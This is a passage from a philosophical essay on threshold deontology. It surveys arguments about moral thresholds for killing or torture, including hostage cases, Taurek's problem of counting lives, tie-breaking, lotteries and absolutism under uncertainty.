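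Another proposal is to judge acts separately from the people who perform them, so that someone who tortures one person to save a thousand does wrong but deserves praise for doing it. This is little help to the person who has to decide, because she still doesn't know whether to avoid the wrong or earn the praise. Others say that torture remains morally wrong, but that we have stronger non-moral reasons to commit it. If so, it is hard to see why we should care what morality requires when the stakes are high.

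The most developed version accepts that a person can have a moral duty to do something that is still wrong. Kramer said this about Melvin, whose torture of Miranda saved her from worse. Political philosophers call it the problem of dirty hands, and Stephen de Wijze describes a prime minister who wholly opposes torture but must order it to find a ticking bomb. Ellis points out in *Deontology and the Arbitrary* that such a view still needs a threshold. We have to say when torture, though still wrong, becomes a duty.

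### Ellis's four propositions

Ellis invented the hostage case to show that no such point can exist. He thinks a threshold deontologist has good reason to accept each of these propositions, although they cannot all be true:

1. There is a number of hostages, *n*, at which the murder stops being wrong and becomes right.
2. Any choice of *n* is arbitrary.
3. The number *n* marks the difference between a right act and a wrong one.
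4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

Ellis supports the second proposition by comparing murder with speeding. Suppose a man speeds along an empty road to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. People may disagree about whether his reason was good enough, but they know what sort of thing would settle it. Speed limits exist to reduce the risk of death and injury, and the driver was also trying to prevent a death. A deontologist can't treat murder this way, because she thinks it is wrong in itself, not because the rule against it serves some aim. Saving the hostages matters to her as an outcome, and Ellis cannot see what common measure would let her compare that outcome with the wrong of murder.

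One response is that a wise person needs no formula and can simply judge when enough lives are at stake. Ellis dismisses this as bluff. The judgment has to rest on something, and the threshold deontologist has already mentioned everything relevant, namely the wrongness of the murder and the number of people it would save. Ten deaths are much worse than two, but that does not explain why the threshold should be ten.

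Perhaps the threshold has a reason that we do not know. Ellis agrees that some moral boundaries could be like this. For example, a person might believe that God gives a foetus its soul at a moment nobody can detect. Ellis thinks this is false, but he can understand it, because there could be facts about persons that we have not discovered. But he can't imagine what we might still discover about the deaths of 27 hostages that would show why 27 is enough and 26 is not.

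The most popular response denies that there is a precise threshold. Just as red turns into orange without a last shade of red, the murder might gradually become less wrong until it is right. Ellis accepts that this could happen. We could even insert a case between killing someone to save 56 people and killing someone to save 57, in which the killing saves 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel.

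But a gradual change still has to happen somewhere, and Ellis thinks it is just as arbitrary to put it roughly between 50 and 60 as roughly between 7 and 20. We can't put the change from red to orange wherever we like, because speakers agree about which shades are clearly red. Agreement doesn't settle moral questions this way, since we must be able to ask whether our whole society is mistaken. Ellis would find it a bizarre mystery if everybody picked 50 and nobody could say why.

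Ellis also argues against accepting the contradiction and hoping that it does no harm. The trouble, Ellis says, arises in exactly the cases for which people want a threshold, and real events have resembled those cases.

This argument is powerful against anyone who claims to know where the threshold lies, but it less clearly refutes the view that there is one. Consequentialists also have to compare very different things, such as a death and a large number of broken arms, and few of them can justify an exact number of broken arms that would be as bad as one death. Ellis himself doubts that the measurements consequentialism needs are coherent. He could reply that deaths and broken arms at least have something in common, since both are bad for people. The threshold deontologist therefore needs to find something that the murder victim's claim and the hostages' claims have in common.

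Ellis also wanted to keep the middle position, and he proposed modelling this part of morality on law. If hostage cases became common, a legislature might amend the law of murder to deal with them. The law's purpose would suggest a rough range for the cut-off, and the legislature would pick a number within it, much as it picks a speed limit. Nobody would object that the exact number was arbitrary. But this solution gives up the belief that murder is wrong simply because of the kind of act it is, which was the reason for being a deontologist. And if the purpose of the law is to protect as many people as possible, the rule has a consequentialist basis even though it often forbids what would do the most good.

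### Where a threshold could come from

Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, proposes replacing the single threshold with a range. Suppose the range runs from 50 lives saved to 100. Murder is forbidden if it would save fewer than 50 people, optional between 50 and 100, and required above 100. To find the range, researchers would ask people about many invented cases and average their considered judgments. The range begins where people on average become unsure what is right and ends where they become sure again. Different cultures could have different ranges.

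Cook replies to Ellis that threshold deontology is only meant to organize common moral beliefs, so consulting them is not arbitrary. If everybody agreed on a threshold of 50, that would show how much weight people give to the constraint and to the lives lost by obeying it. Even if nearly everyone's intuition favoured a threshold of 56, Alexander would ask for a deeper explanation of why that should settle the matter.

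Cook's procedure also has a gap. A person who can't decide whether to kill one to save seventy may believe that one of the choices is gravely wrong but not know which, so her indecision doesn't show that she thinks both are permissible. Cook also leaves out the answers of strict absolutists and consequentialists, on the ground that they do not share common sense. We could then use the survey to estimate where people who believe in thresholds put them, but not to find out whether any thresholds exist.

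Brennan's approach is to ask what may count towards the threshold in the first place. In an article of 1995 she proposed three requirements for overriding a right:

- The total at stake must be large enough.
- Each person who counts towards the total must have more than some minimum at stake.
- At least one of them must stand to lose as much as the person whose right is overridden.

Under Brennan's conditions, no number of mild headaches could justify a murder. Cook thinks the conditions exclude too much. Suppose a million people will each lose a thumb unless you remove one person's arm. The conditions forbid this because no beneficiary has as much at stake as the victim. But if one person whose arm is in danger joins the million, their thumbs can count too, and the operation might be justified. The conditions also don't specify how large the total benefit has to be, so they leave Ellis's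 question unanswered.

Alexander had complained that thresholds were a desperate addition to deontology, made only to avoid counterexamples. Moore replied in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a volume on Alexander's work edited by Heidi Hurd. Moore argued that the constraint takes priority in ordinary cases because it is more stringent than the obligation to bring about good results. On his account, the obligation to prevent disaster takes priority in a catastrophe for the same reason, and the threshold is the point at which it becomes the more stringent of the two.

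This makes the threshold look much less ad hoc. It also brings Moore close to Ross, since he now weighs two obligations on a single scale both above and below the threshold. Moore recognized that he needed an independent account of stringency. If we can measure the stringency of the rule against murder only by asking how many lives would override it, stringency cannot explain why it takes that many.

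### Alexander's hostages

Alexander argues that even if we knew where the threshold was, it would have absurd effects on nearby cases. Cook discusses several of Alexander's examples, in which the police may torture an innocent person if and only if it would save at least 100 lives.

In one case, a terrorist has hidden 99 hostages with a bomb. The police have caught his mother, who had no part in the crime, and he would reveal the location if they tortured her. But 99 deaths is one short of the threshold for torturing her. A man in a wheelchair is near the bomb, far enough away that the explosion might injure him but would not kill him. The police trick him into moving closer. Now 100 people will die, so the police may torture the mother. The terrorist talks, and everybody goes free. The man in the wheelchair may even be better off, since he is no longer in danger of injury. Only the mother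 is worse off, and the only change from her point of view is that the police have put somebody else in danger.

Cook replies that the police should not have lured the man, because they used him as a means to make the torture permissible. Saving 99 people is not enough to justify both wrongs, though saving a million might be. But he accepts that the torture itself is permissible after the trick. This result resembles the loopholes that Katz described, and a threshold deontologist could avoid it with a rule like Ferzan's about provocation. Under such a rule, people whom the police endanger to reach the threshold would not count towards it.

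Such a rule would not cover accidents. Suppose the man takes a wrong turning and ends up beside the bomb. The 99 hostages should welcome his arrival, because they would have died if he had stayed away. Any rule on which one more life can make torture permissible has this consequence. If the wrongness of torture fades gradually as the numbers rise, his arrival would make only a small difference, but we would again face Ellis's question of where the fading should begin.

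In another of Alexander's cases, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in different places, each with a bomb. The police torture his mother on live television, and he eventually tells them where to find one hostage. Only 99 people are now in danger, so it seems that the police have to stop. They have then tortured an innocent woman to save one person, which the theory was supposed to forbid. Alexander compares the other 99 hostages to the water at the bottom of a reservoir, which serves only to lift the water at the top over the dam.

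Cook says the police should carry on because the torture is a single process that saves 100 people, and the whole benefit justifies it from beginning to end. If the terrorist were going to stop talking after fifty people were saved, the torture would have been wrong from the start. The hostages' deaths matter only because they are people whose lives have value, so the hostages are not mere counterweights.

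Cook's reply gives the right answer about the total, but it makes the past matter in a strange way. Suppose two police forces each hold a terrorist's mother, and each still has 99 of 100 hostages to find. The first force has already tortured her and rescued a hostage. The second has not touched her, because one hostage escaped by himself. Cook's view allows the first force to continue but forbids the second to begin, although the future benefits are the same. The woman who has already suffered therefore has less protection than the one who has not. A consequentialist would treat the two women alike. A deontologist may insist that history matters, but it usually matters because of what people have done, promised or agreed to, and the first woman differs from the second only in having been tortured.

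### Reasoning past the threshold

Moore compared the threshold to the height of a dam, an image he credited to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Water can rise behind a dam for a long time without affecting the valley below, until it spills over. The comparison explains how bad results can matter all along yet make no difference until they are bad enough, but it doesn't explain how we should act after that point.

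Suppose the threshold for killing one innocent person is 100 lives, and a commander can choose between two plans. Plan A kills one person and saves 100. Plan B kills two people and saves 102. More people survive under Plan B, but killing the second person saves only two more people.

| Rule past the threshold | Calculation | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize lives saved minus lives taken | A: 99; B: 100 | B |
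| Count each of your own killings as ten deaths | A: 90; B: 82 | A |
| Require 100 more lives for each additional victim | The second victim adds only 2 | A |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions the first two methods and notes that it is unclear which is right. If consequentialism takes over past the threshold, anyone who may kill one person may also kill a second to save two more. That would be surprising in a theory that forbids killing one person to save two when nobody else is in danger. The third method avoids this by applying the constraint to each victim separately.

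In a third case of Alexander's, a terrorist has 100 hostages, and the police have caught his innocent brother and sister. They don't know whether torturing one sibling would be enough, so they torture both. The theory permits them to torture one person to save 100, but not to torture two. Alexander asks whose rights they have violated. It cannot be only the brother's or only the sister's, because nothing distinguishes the two, and it seems odd to say both when the police would have been permitted to torture either one alone.

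A threshold deontologist could answer that the police violated the rights of both. Torturing the brother would have been justified only under a plan that spared the sister, and the police did not follow such a plan. They were not entitled to use either sibling just because the number reached 100. This answer fits the third rule in the table better than the first, since someone who simply maximizes lives past the threshold would not object to torturing both if it raised the chance of success enough.

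### Is it still deontology?

Saul Smilansky argued in 2003 that threshold deontology is misnamed. In his example, terrorists will destroy a major city unless the authorities punish an innocent person. Perhaps the authorities should do it. But punishing the innocent is a clear example of injustice, and Smilansky holds that deontology requires opposing it. Someone who accepts the punishment does so on consequentialist grounds. Since she otherwise follows deontology, Smilansky calls her a pluralist, a person who recognizes more than one basic kind of moral consideration. He thinks the usual label hides how mixed ordinary morality is.

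Cook replies that the mixture is far from equal. On Nagel's figure, it takes about fifty lives to outweigh one murder, so constraints decide nearly every case anyone will meet. A moderate deontologist keeps her promises and doesn't kill people, usually without considering the results. She also thinks that breaking a constraint is somewhat wrong even when justified, whereas refusing to break it is not wrong at all until the threshold is reached. Cook concedes that a theory with low thresholds might deserve Smilansky's label.

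The ratio alone can't show that a theory is deontological. A consequentialist who counts a murder of her own as fifty times worse than an ordinary death would refuse to kill in many of the same cases, and Amartya Sen's work suggests that such a theory could match a sliding threshold exactly. On the other hand, Smilansky's charge helps the critics of absolute rules less than it may appear to, because a pluralist is not a consequentialist. If he is right that people who allow exceptions for catastrophes are pluralists, they have kept their original moral concern and added a second.

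Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, looks for the difference from consequentialism in what a constraint still requires of us after it has been overridden. She compares two people who each have a duty to act. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, can save 10,000 lives by giving a million dollars to an efficient charity. Janik can save 10,001 people from a bomb, but the device that disarms it is inside an innocent bystander, and he can't remove it without killing him. Each saves 10,000 lives on balance, yet we admire Claudia if she feels proud and excited, and think something is wrong with Janik if he feels the same way.

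Johnson considers what Janik should feel instead. Williams described the "agent-regret" of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Agent-regret is too weak for Janik, who killed on purpose. Ordinary remorse is too strong, because it suggests he should have acted differently. Johnson borrows de Wijze's term "tragic-remorse" for a mixture of guilt, shame, anguish and pride that suits someone who has done a terrible thing because he had to. De Wijze would say Janik did wrong in order to do right, while Johnson says Janik did nothing wrong but still owes his victim this response. Claudia owes nobody such a response, and Johnson takes this to show that a constraint still applied to Janik when he broke it.

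A consequentialist might also want Janik to feel remorse, since people who can kill cheerfully are dangerous. So Johnson needs a separate argument that the exception has a deontological ground. She begins with respect for persons, which most deontologists use to explain why we may not kill one person to save others. If we justify the exception by total welfare, we let something else outweigh respect for the victim. Johnson argues instead that respect itself requires the exception, because the people whom the bomb would kill are persons too.

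To respect them, she says, Janik must include them in his deliberation, and he doesn't really include them if no number of them could change his decision. She adds that harming somebody shows much greater disrespect than allowing harm, so a killing must save far more than five people to be justified. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen uses *unignorability* for the extent to which others may not allow a person to come to harm, as a counterpart to Kamm's *inviolability*, the extent to which others may not harm her. Threshold deontologists give people more unignorability than absolutists do, but less inviolability.

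This is at least a candidate for the common measure that Ellis could not find. The victim and the people he could save all have claims to respect, so we can compare their claims without weighing respect against welfare. It also gives the threshold deontologist a reason for her exception that a strict consequentialist does not share. Johnson admits that it does not show where the threshold lies, which she leaves to our judgments about cases. She is also unsure about losses that do not fall on persons. On her view, breaking someone's little finger to save a species of tree might be forbidden, except to the extent that people or animals would suffer from the species' disappearance.

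An absolutist can still reject the argument's central step. Her refusal to kill the bystander doesn't mean she has ignored the 10,001 people, since she may be willing to spend all her money, risk her life and lie to the bomber for their sake. Similarly, a judge who refuses to frame an innocent man has not thereby ignored the victims of a riot.

### A threshold from a repeated game

In *A contractualist approach to threshold deontology*, Nissan-Rozen, Nisan and Nisan (2026) try to justify a threshold without weighing respect or welfare in individual cases. They start from promises that governments make to oil and gas companies. The price of oil rose from about $20 a barrel in 1999 to more than $100 in 2008, and more than thirty countries changed their petroleum contracts or tax rules during that decade. Britain, for example, raised a supplementary tax on producers from 10 per cent to 20 and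 then to 32. The economist Robert Aumann objected to a similar change in Israel, saying that you can't alter the rules during the game. Yet many companies accepted the new terms and kept investing.

The model has two players, a government and a company. In each round, the government sets low or high taxes, and the company either works hard to find oil or makes little effort.

| | Company makes an effort | Company makes little effort |
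|---|---|---|
| Low taxes | 3 | 0 |
| High taxes | 4 | 1 |

If they play only once, the government will set high taxes, because it does better with them whatever the company does. The company expects this and makes little effort, so each gets 1. If the government had set low taxes and the company had made a real effort, each would have got 3.

If they play again and again, the company can punish a broken promise. Suppose it makes an effort as long as taxes stay low, but stops for ever after one betrayal. The government can gain 1 by raising taxes today, and will then lose 2 in every later round. Let *δ* be the value of a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. The later losses are worth 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) today, so keeping the promise is worthwhile if

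1 ≤ 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which is true whenever *δ* is at least one third. A government that cares even moderately about the future will keep its word.

Now suppose the stakes vary, so that all the payoffs in a round are multiplied by a random number *x*, drawn at the start of the round. The discovery of an enormous gas field, for example, would make *x* large. Let *μ* be the average value of *x*. Raising taxes today gains the government *x*, while the future losses average 2*δμ*/(1 − *δ*), whatever today's *x* is. With *δ* = 0.9 and *μ* = 1, those losses are 18. If *x* never exceeds 18, the government can keep its promise every time. But if *x* can be much larger, the threat of punishment will eventually be too weak. Nissan-Rozen and colleagues prove that when *x* is above 27, the government sets high taxes in every equilibrium, that is, in every pair of strategies where neither player would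 gain by changing only their own.

An unconditional promise is therefore unstable when the stakes can be extreme, but a promise with a threshold can last. Both sides understand that taxes will be low up to some value of *x* and high above it. When a huge discovery comes, the government raises taxes, and the company, which expected this, makes little effort in that round and cooperates again in the next. The company punishes only a tax rise below the threshold. Under one standard distribution of the stakes, the threshold could be anywhere from about 0.12 to 17.99. A high threshold is better for both players because they cooperate more often. Their average payoff is just under 3 at the top of the range, almost what they would get if the promise never failed, and barely above 1 at the bottom.

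Nissan-Rozen and colleagues need a moral premise to derive a permission from this result. They assume that where other moral principles leave a conflict unresolved, we should follow the norms of an implicit social contract, and that the contract can include only norms that people would be willing to keep. A promise never to raise taxes fails this test when extreme stakes are possible. The government therefore breaks no real promise when it raises taxes after an enormous discovery, because no rational company could have believed the promise covered such a case.

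The justification rests on agreement, so the exception does not have to come from comparing total results. It also answers part of Ellis's complaint, since the payoffs and the players' patience limit where the threshold can be. If *δ* rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the 18 in the example becomes 198, and the government can keep its word through much greater temptations. This still leaves a wide range of possible thresholds, and the argument for choosing a high one is that it makes everyone better off. The choice is similar to the one Ellis's legislature makes when it picks a point within a range fixed by the law's purpose.

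The paper's abstract claims that any social contract needs exceptions for extreme circumstances to be stable. The model supports a narrower claim, because a promise without exceptions is stable when the stakes stay moderate. The model also concerns parties who will meet again and can punish each other. An oil company can punish the other party by stopping drilling, but the bystander whom Janik kills can't punish anyone. Nissan-Rozen and colleagues say that their argument probably does not extend to every constraint, and that some rules, such as the one against hurting people for pleasure, may not need a contract.

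Even for promises, the threshold marks the point at which a self-interested government would break a promise, which need not be the point at which keeping it would be a disaster for anyone. In the model, a treasury that stands to gain a fortune has the same excuse for breaking a promise as one trying to prevent a famine.

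## Equal claims, ranked rules and the counting of lives

Many people who would never kill one person to save others still count lives when a rescue involves no killing. Suppose you have the only boat near two islands where castaways are starving. A is alone on one island, and B and C are on the other. You can reach only one island in time, and all three are strangers to you. Most people, including most deontologists, think you should save B and C.

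The obvious reason to save B and C rather than A, that two deaths are worse than one, relies on aggregation. It adds B's loss to C's and lets the total outweigh A's claim. An absolutist who accepts this reason must explain why the same addition doesn't justify the operation in Transplant. She could avoid the problem by refusing to count lives, or by finding a reason to save B and C that doesn't add their claims.

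### Taurek's coin

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, refused to decide whom to save by counting lives. He discussed Foot's case of a scarce drug that can save either five patients or one. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin to give each an even chance of living. He would do the same if the choice were between fifty people and one.

Taurek began with David's point of view. If the drug belongs to David, he may take it himself, and Taurek thought the five would be murderers if they attacked him for it. If someone told David that five deaths would be worse than his, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" His death would be worse for him, and theirs would be worse for each of them. Taurek did not see what it could mean to add that their deaths would be worse in themselves.

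Suppose the drug is yours and David is your friend. Taurek thought you could give it to him, because you may care about David's life as much as David does. If you had a duty to save the five, your fondness for David would not cancel it, just as an army doctor who owes the drug to five of his own soldiers can't give it to a foreign friend instead. Taurek concluded that you have no duty to save the five, and neither does someone with no friends among the six.

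This argument relies on the principle that you may do for another person whatever he could permissibly do for himself. A man may keep his own arm rather than give it up to save a stranger's life, so the principle implies that a third party may save the man's arm and let the stranger die. Taurek accepted this awkward consequence, but many people would rather reject the principle and say that the man has a special permission to protect his own body.

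Taurek also argued that losses to different people don't add up to a larger loss. When fifty people each have a mild headache, nobody has a migraine, and none of the five patients would lose more than David would. This is a good reason not to treat a group as a single person who suffers the total, but it leaves open whether B's loss and C's loss are two separate reasons to go to their island.

Taurek knew his view would look absurd if a Coast Guard captain tossed a coin during a volcanic eruption and sailed away from the crowded end of an island. He allowed that the captain might have a duty to go to the larger group, but he based that duty on an agreement. People who paid for the boat together, without knowing where they would be in an emergency, could all accept a policy of saving the most people because it gave each of them the best chance of being saved.

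Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, points out that Taurek thought you may save either group, and never said everyone must toss a coin. Anscombe had reached a similar conclusion in a short 1967 note on Foot's case. She argued that if someone gave the drug to the one patient, none of the other five could complain that he had been wronged, though she thought their number could be an intelligible reason for saving them. So an absolutist does not have to believe in a duty to save the greater number, though most would like to.

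### Breaking the tie

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to justify saving B and C without aggregation. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, tests moral principles by asking whether any individual could reasonably reject them, and it does not let people pool their objections. The argument has four steps:

1. A and B have equally strong claims to your help.
2. If only A and B were in danger, their claims would balance, and you could go to either island.
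3. C is also in danger, on B's island. If you still treated the choice as a tie, you would be deciding as if C were not there.
4. C could reasonably reject a principle that ignored her in this way. Her claim must therefore make a difference, so it breaks the tie.

Once you reach C's island, you can also save B without giving up anything more. A utilitarian would reach the same verdict, but C objects on her own behalf and does not appeal to any total.

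Michael Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, objected that this argument combines claims after all. If we compare the castaways one at a time, A's claim ties with B's and then with C's. *Numbers without aggregation* (Henning 2023) describes this result as two ties and no tie-breaker. C's claim can decide the case only if B's claim still offsets A's, because without B, C would merely tie with A.

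Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, examined the different ideas of pairwise comparison behind this dispute. Henning reports that she later agreed that the argument was open to Otsuka's objection. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*, quotes Scanlon's remark that the part of his book on aggregation seemed to him the least satisfactory.

Rahul Kumar replied that B is saved by the luck of being on the same island as C, not by a combined claim. This explains why B gets a place in the boat, but not why the boat goes to C instead of A.

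Iwao Hirose preferred another argument of Kamm's, which compares three outcomes:

- *X*: only A survives.
- *Y*: only B survives.
- *Z*: B and C survive.

*X* and *Y* are equally good, since they differ only in who survives. *Z* is better than *Y*, because it is better for C and worse for nobody. So *Z* must be better than *X*, and no step adds one person's loss to another's.

Brooks (2002), in *Saving the Greatest Number*, objects that *Y* is not among the rescuer's options. But we can compare outcomes we can't bring about, so this is not a serious difficulty. Muñoz makes the better objection that two things can be on a par, with neither better than the other, and still not be interchangeable. Suppose you can't rank a career in teaching above or below one in music. A slightly higher salary would make the teaching career better than it was, but might not make it better than the music career.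 Taurek could likewise say that *Z* is better than *Y* but not better than *X*.

Even if Hirose's argument works, it may not help an absolutist, because it avoids adding claims by ranking outcomes. A rescuer who relies on it saves B and C because their survival is the better outcome.

Another defence of counting appeals to equality. Derek Parfit, a philosopher sympathetic to consequentialism, wrote in reply to Taurek: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Muñoz thinks the conclusion does not follow, and compares the rescue to a vote. One extra vote can break a tie under majority rule, while any single voter can block all the others under a unanimity rule. Both rules treat all voters alike, so treating people as equals does not by itself require us to let an additional person break a tie.

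Henning uses the comparison with voting to argue for saving B and C. He thinks people whose lives are at stake have a claim to share in the decision. The rescuer should follow a majority vote, because that gives each of them as much influence as impartiality allows. If everyone votes for their own island, B and C win. If the rescuer can't ask them, he should assume that they would vote that way. But if all three castaways radio to ask for a coin toss, he should toss a coin, even if he thinks they are making a mistake.

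On Henning's account, the rescuer counts votes to respect each person's claim to a say, and the number of survivors is only a consequence. Muñoz replies that Henning assumes a single changed vote should be able to break a tie, but does not derive this from equality. A unanimity rule gives people more power to create ties, and Muñoz asks why this power should matter less than the power to break them.

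Refusing to combine claims has problems of its own. Otsuka does not recommend it, and in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* he describes a case in which four people have lost the use of all their limbs and you have three pills. One pill restores both arms to any of the first three people, and further pills do nothing more for them. The fourth person regains the use of one limb for each pill he takes.

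| Pills for the fourth person | Limbs he regains | People in the group of three who regain both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

Moving a pill from the fourth person to one of the others costs him one limb and gives the other person two, so each row is better than the row below it. But the last row is better than the top one if you refuse to add up benefits to different people, because it gives one person three limbs, which is more than anyone gets in the top row. So whichever row you choose, another is better.

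Taurek might escape this objection, because he does not accept that you must always help the person with more to lose. Scanlon is more vulnerable to it. Otsuka admits that ordinary views about aggregation can also produce circular rankings, though his example takes 25 small steps to get from one person in excruciating pain to 34 million in the mildest pain.

Otsuka seems right that the tie-breaking argument combines B's and C's claims, so a code that uses the argument allows a form of aggregation. The form is narrow, because it combines claims only after equal claims have balanced each other. A headache never balances a life, so the argument doesn't allow a million headaches to outweigh a life.

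### Giving A a chance

A weighted lottery takes the numbers into account without guaranteeing that B and C are saved. You write the three names on slips of paper, draw one and sail to that person's island. Each name has a 1/3 chance of being drawn. Drawing either B's or C's name saves them both, so each has a 2/3 chance of survival.

| Method | A's chance | B's chance and C's chance | Average number saved |
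|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Draw a name | 1/3 | 2/3 | About 1.67 |
| Save the greater number | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With 99 people on the second island, the coin would save 50 on average and the draw about 98. The draw also lets C's presence make a difference without letting anyone's claims defeat A's in advance. It adds up the chances that each person's name will bring the boat to their island, rather than adding up losses. But A may not be satisfied with a one-in-a-hundred chance, and the draw still carries a small risk that 99 people will die to save one.

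Henning argues that a lottery with fixed odds ignores what the castaways want. Ben Saunders's version answers this objection by having the castaways vote and then drawing one vote at random. If everyone votes for their own island, the chances are again 1/3 and 2/3.

Henning replies that if chances matter so much, people should be able to vote on them too. This would give a clever voter too much power. Suppose eight of nine voters want one island to have a 90 per cent chance, and the ninth wants it to have 80 per cent. If she votes for zero, the island's chance becomes the average of the votes, (8 × 0.9 + 0)/9 = 0.8, which is what she wanted. Saunders could restrict people to voting for an island, but Henning thinks nothing would justify the restriction.

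In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Lawlor holds that numbers matter, but that a coin toss may be better when the groups are almost equal, as with 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001.

### Duties in a fixed order

A code can also settle some conflicts by ranking its duties. *Graded absolutism*, a position in Christian ethics that the theologian Norman Geisler defended, holds that God's moral laws are all absolute but that some are higher than others. When two laws conflict, a person should obey the higher one and is not guilty of breaking the lower one. If protecting life ranks above telling the truth, you should lie to the murderer at the door in Kant's example. Kramer would say you had chosen correctly but still done wrong. A graded absolutist would say you had done nothing wrong, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

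The higher law has lexical priority, so you consider a lower one only if the higher one does not decide between your options. This ranking implies that you should tell a thousand lies to protect one life, even if the lies will cost a great many people their savings. A consequentialist's answer would depend on how many people lost money and how much they lost.

Critics such as Allan suspect that life ranks above truth only because a death is a worse result than a false belief. Graded absolutists say they rank duties by how closely each fits the commandments to love God and one's neighbour. Even if Allan were right about the ranking's origin, a fixed ranking would not change whenever a particular lie did more harm than a death. Results would then justify the ranking in general, as they justify the rules in rule consequentialism, but nobody would compare results to decide a case.

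An absolutist also has to choose the highest duty carefully. If it is simply to preserve life, it could require the surgeon in Transplant to operate. The absolutist needs to separate the duty not to kill from the duty to rescue and rank the first above the second. The surgeon then has to refuse, however many patients are waiting.

Ranking duties doesn't help when the same duty is on both sides, as in the case of the two islands. A more detailed ranking might help if A were your daughter or had hired your boat in advance, because you would then owe her something you didn't owe B and C. But if all three are strangers, you have one duty to rescue that you can fulfil in two ways, and the code has to settle the choice by a coin toss, a lottery or a count of the lives saved.

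### Removing the forbidden options first

The doctor who shared out the scarce drug but refused to perform the transplant decided in two stages. She first ruled out the options that her code forbids, then compared the rest by how many lives each would save.

Suppose a captain uses the same procedure. Four people are stuck on a rock to the north and five on a rock to the south, and he has time to reach only one rock. If he threw his deckhand overboard to drown, the lighter boat would be fast enough to reach both.

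| Option | Deaths | Stage one | Stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drown the deckhand and reach both rocks | 1 | Removed | |
| Go south | 4 | Kept | Chosen |
| Go north | 5 | Kept | |
| Stay in harbour | 9 | Kept | |

A simple consequentialist would drown the deckhand. The captain goes south instead, so three more people die. If more people were on the rocks, he might go to a different rock, but no number of people would make drowning the deckhand an option again.

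Stage one can also rule out every option. Imagine that Foot's tram driver can steer into five workmen or into two, or can stop the tram by pushing his only passenger under the wheels. If his code forbids killing an innocent person in any way, it forbids all three options. If he then ignores stage one and counts the deaths, he will push the passenger, which is the kind of killing that most absolutists want to rule out.

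He has better ways to repair the code. If it forbids only intentional killing, both tracks pass stage one, and he steers towards the two workmen. He could also rank his prohibitions, and give up the ban on killing as a side effect before the ban on killing as a means. Either way, he counts lives only to choose between the tracks. A tie-breaking rule is therefore much riskier for an absolutist when every option is forbidden than when several are permitted.

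The less stage one rules out, the more stage two decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology describes views on which the ban on killing does not cover helping someone else to kill, or hastening a death that is about to happen anyway. On such a view, you may not kill a policeman to save your family from terrorists, but you might be allowed to drive the terrorists to him. The more acts a code exempts from its bans in this way, the more often results will determine what to do, and the closer its verdicts will be to a consequentialist's.

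Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, accepts "consequentialism plus constraints" as a description of this kind of theory. For cases that involve no killing, he proposes a filter on claims to be helped. If one person has a much stronger claim than any competing claimant, you should help her. Otherwise you should bring about the best outcome. You should therefore save a dying woman rather than cure any number of mild headaches, but preventing enough cases of paraplegia could matter more than saving her.

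### Does counting at sea justify drowning the deckhand?

The captain's second stage is consequentialist in procedure because he compares results. He also reaches the same verdicts as a simple consequentialist would if drowning the deckhand were impossible. Whether the justification is also consequentialist depends on why he counts lives. It is if he goes south because four deaths are a better outcome than five. If he accepts Scanlon's argument, he goes south because the fifth person could reasonably object to a principle that ignored her.

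A critic may ask why one additional life is enough to send the boat south when nine lives are not enough to justify drowning the deckhand. On the tie-breaking argument, an additional claim matters only when the other claims balance. The deckhand's claim not to be killed does not balance with a castaway's claim to rescue, because the captain may not drown him to save one person. Since there is no tie, adding a second castaway, or a ninth, cannot break one. To justify drowning the deckhand, the critic must also assume that claims to rescue can add up until they outweigh a claim not to be killed. Threshold deontologists accept this assumption, but choosing the southern rock does not commit the captain to it.

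Otsuka's objection makes the premise harder to dismiss. If B's and C's claims can combine to defeat an equal claim, a critic can ask why more claims could not combine to defeat a stronger one. The absolutist can consistently answer that the claim not to be killed has lexical priority, but she has to defend that priority separately.

Henning's argument from voting is easier to confine to rescues, and he says it does not apply to harming people. The castaways will all die if nobody makes a decision, so each has an interest in having one made. The deckhand is safe unless the captain decides to kill him, so he has no such reason to put his life to a vote.

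An absolutist who counts lives loses one defence of her prohibition. Taurek can refuse to drown the deckhand because he thinks nine deaths are not worse than one. A captain who has just gone south because more people were there can't say that numbers never matter, so he has to explain what makes killing the deckhand wrong that doesn't apply equally to leaving four people on a rock.

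## Absolute prohibitions when the facts are uncertain

The captain who refuses to drown his deckhand knows exactly what would happen if he did. People who have to decide whether to shoot, convict or even drive usually know much less. An absolute rule against killing the innocent does not settle whether an act is permitted when it probably won't kill anyone innocent but might.

Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) describes a skier heading down a mountain who will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can save them only by shooting him dead. Suppose your moral code lets you kill a murderer to stop him, but absolutely forbids killing someone who threatens others by accident. You can't tell whether the skier is trying to kill the ten or doesn't know they are there.

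Some absolutists would shoot him either way, because Anscombe's definition of innocence does not cover unwitting attackers. Huemer therefore prefers the example of a criminal trial in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010). Anscombe held that nobody may ever knowingly punish a person for a crime he did not commit, and no court is ever completely certain of a defendant's guilt.

### Three rules that fail

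Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence you have, that an act is of the forbidden kind. Huemer thinks an absolutist has three options:

- Forbid the act whenever *p* is above 0.
- Forbid the act only when *p* is 1.
- Forbid the act when *p* is above some limit *t* between 0 and 1, and let good enough results justify it when *p* is below *t*.

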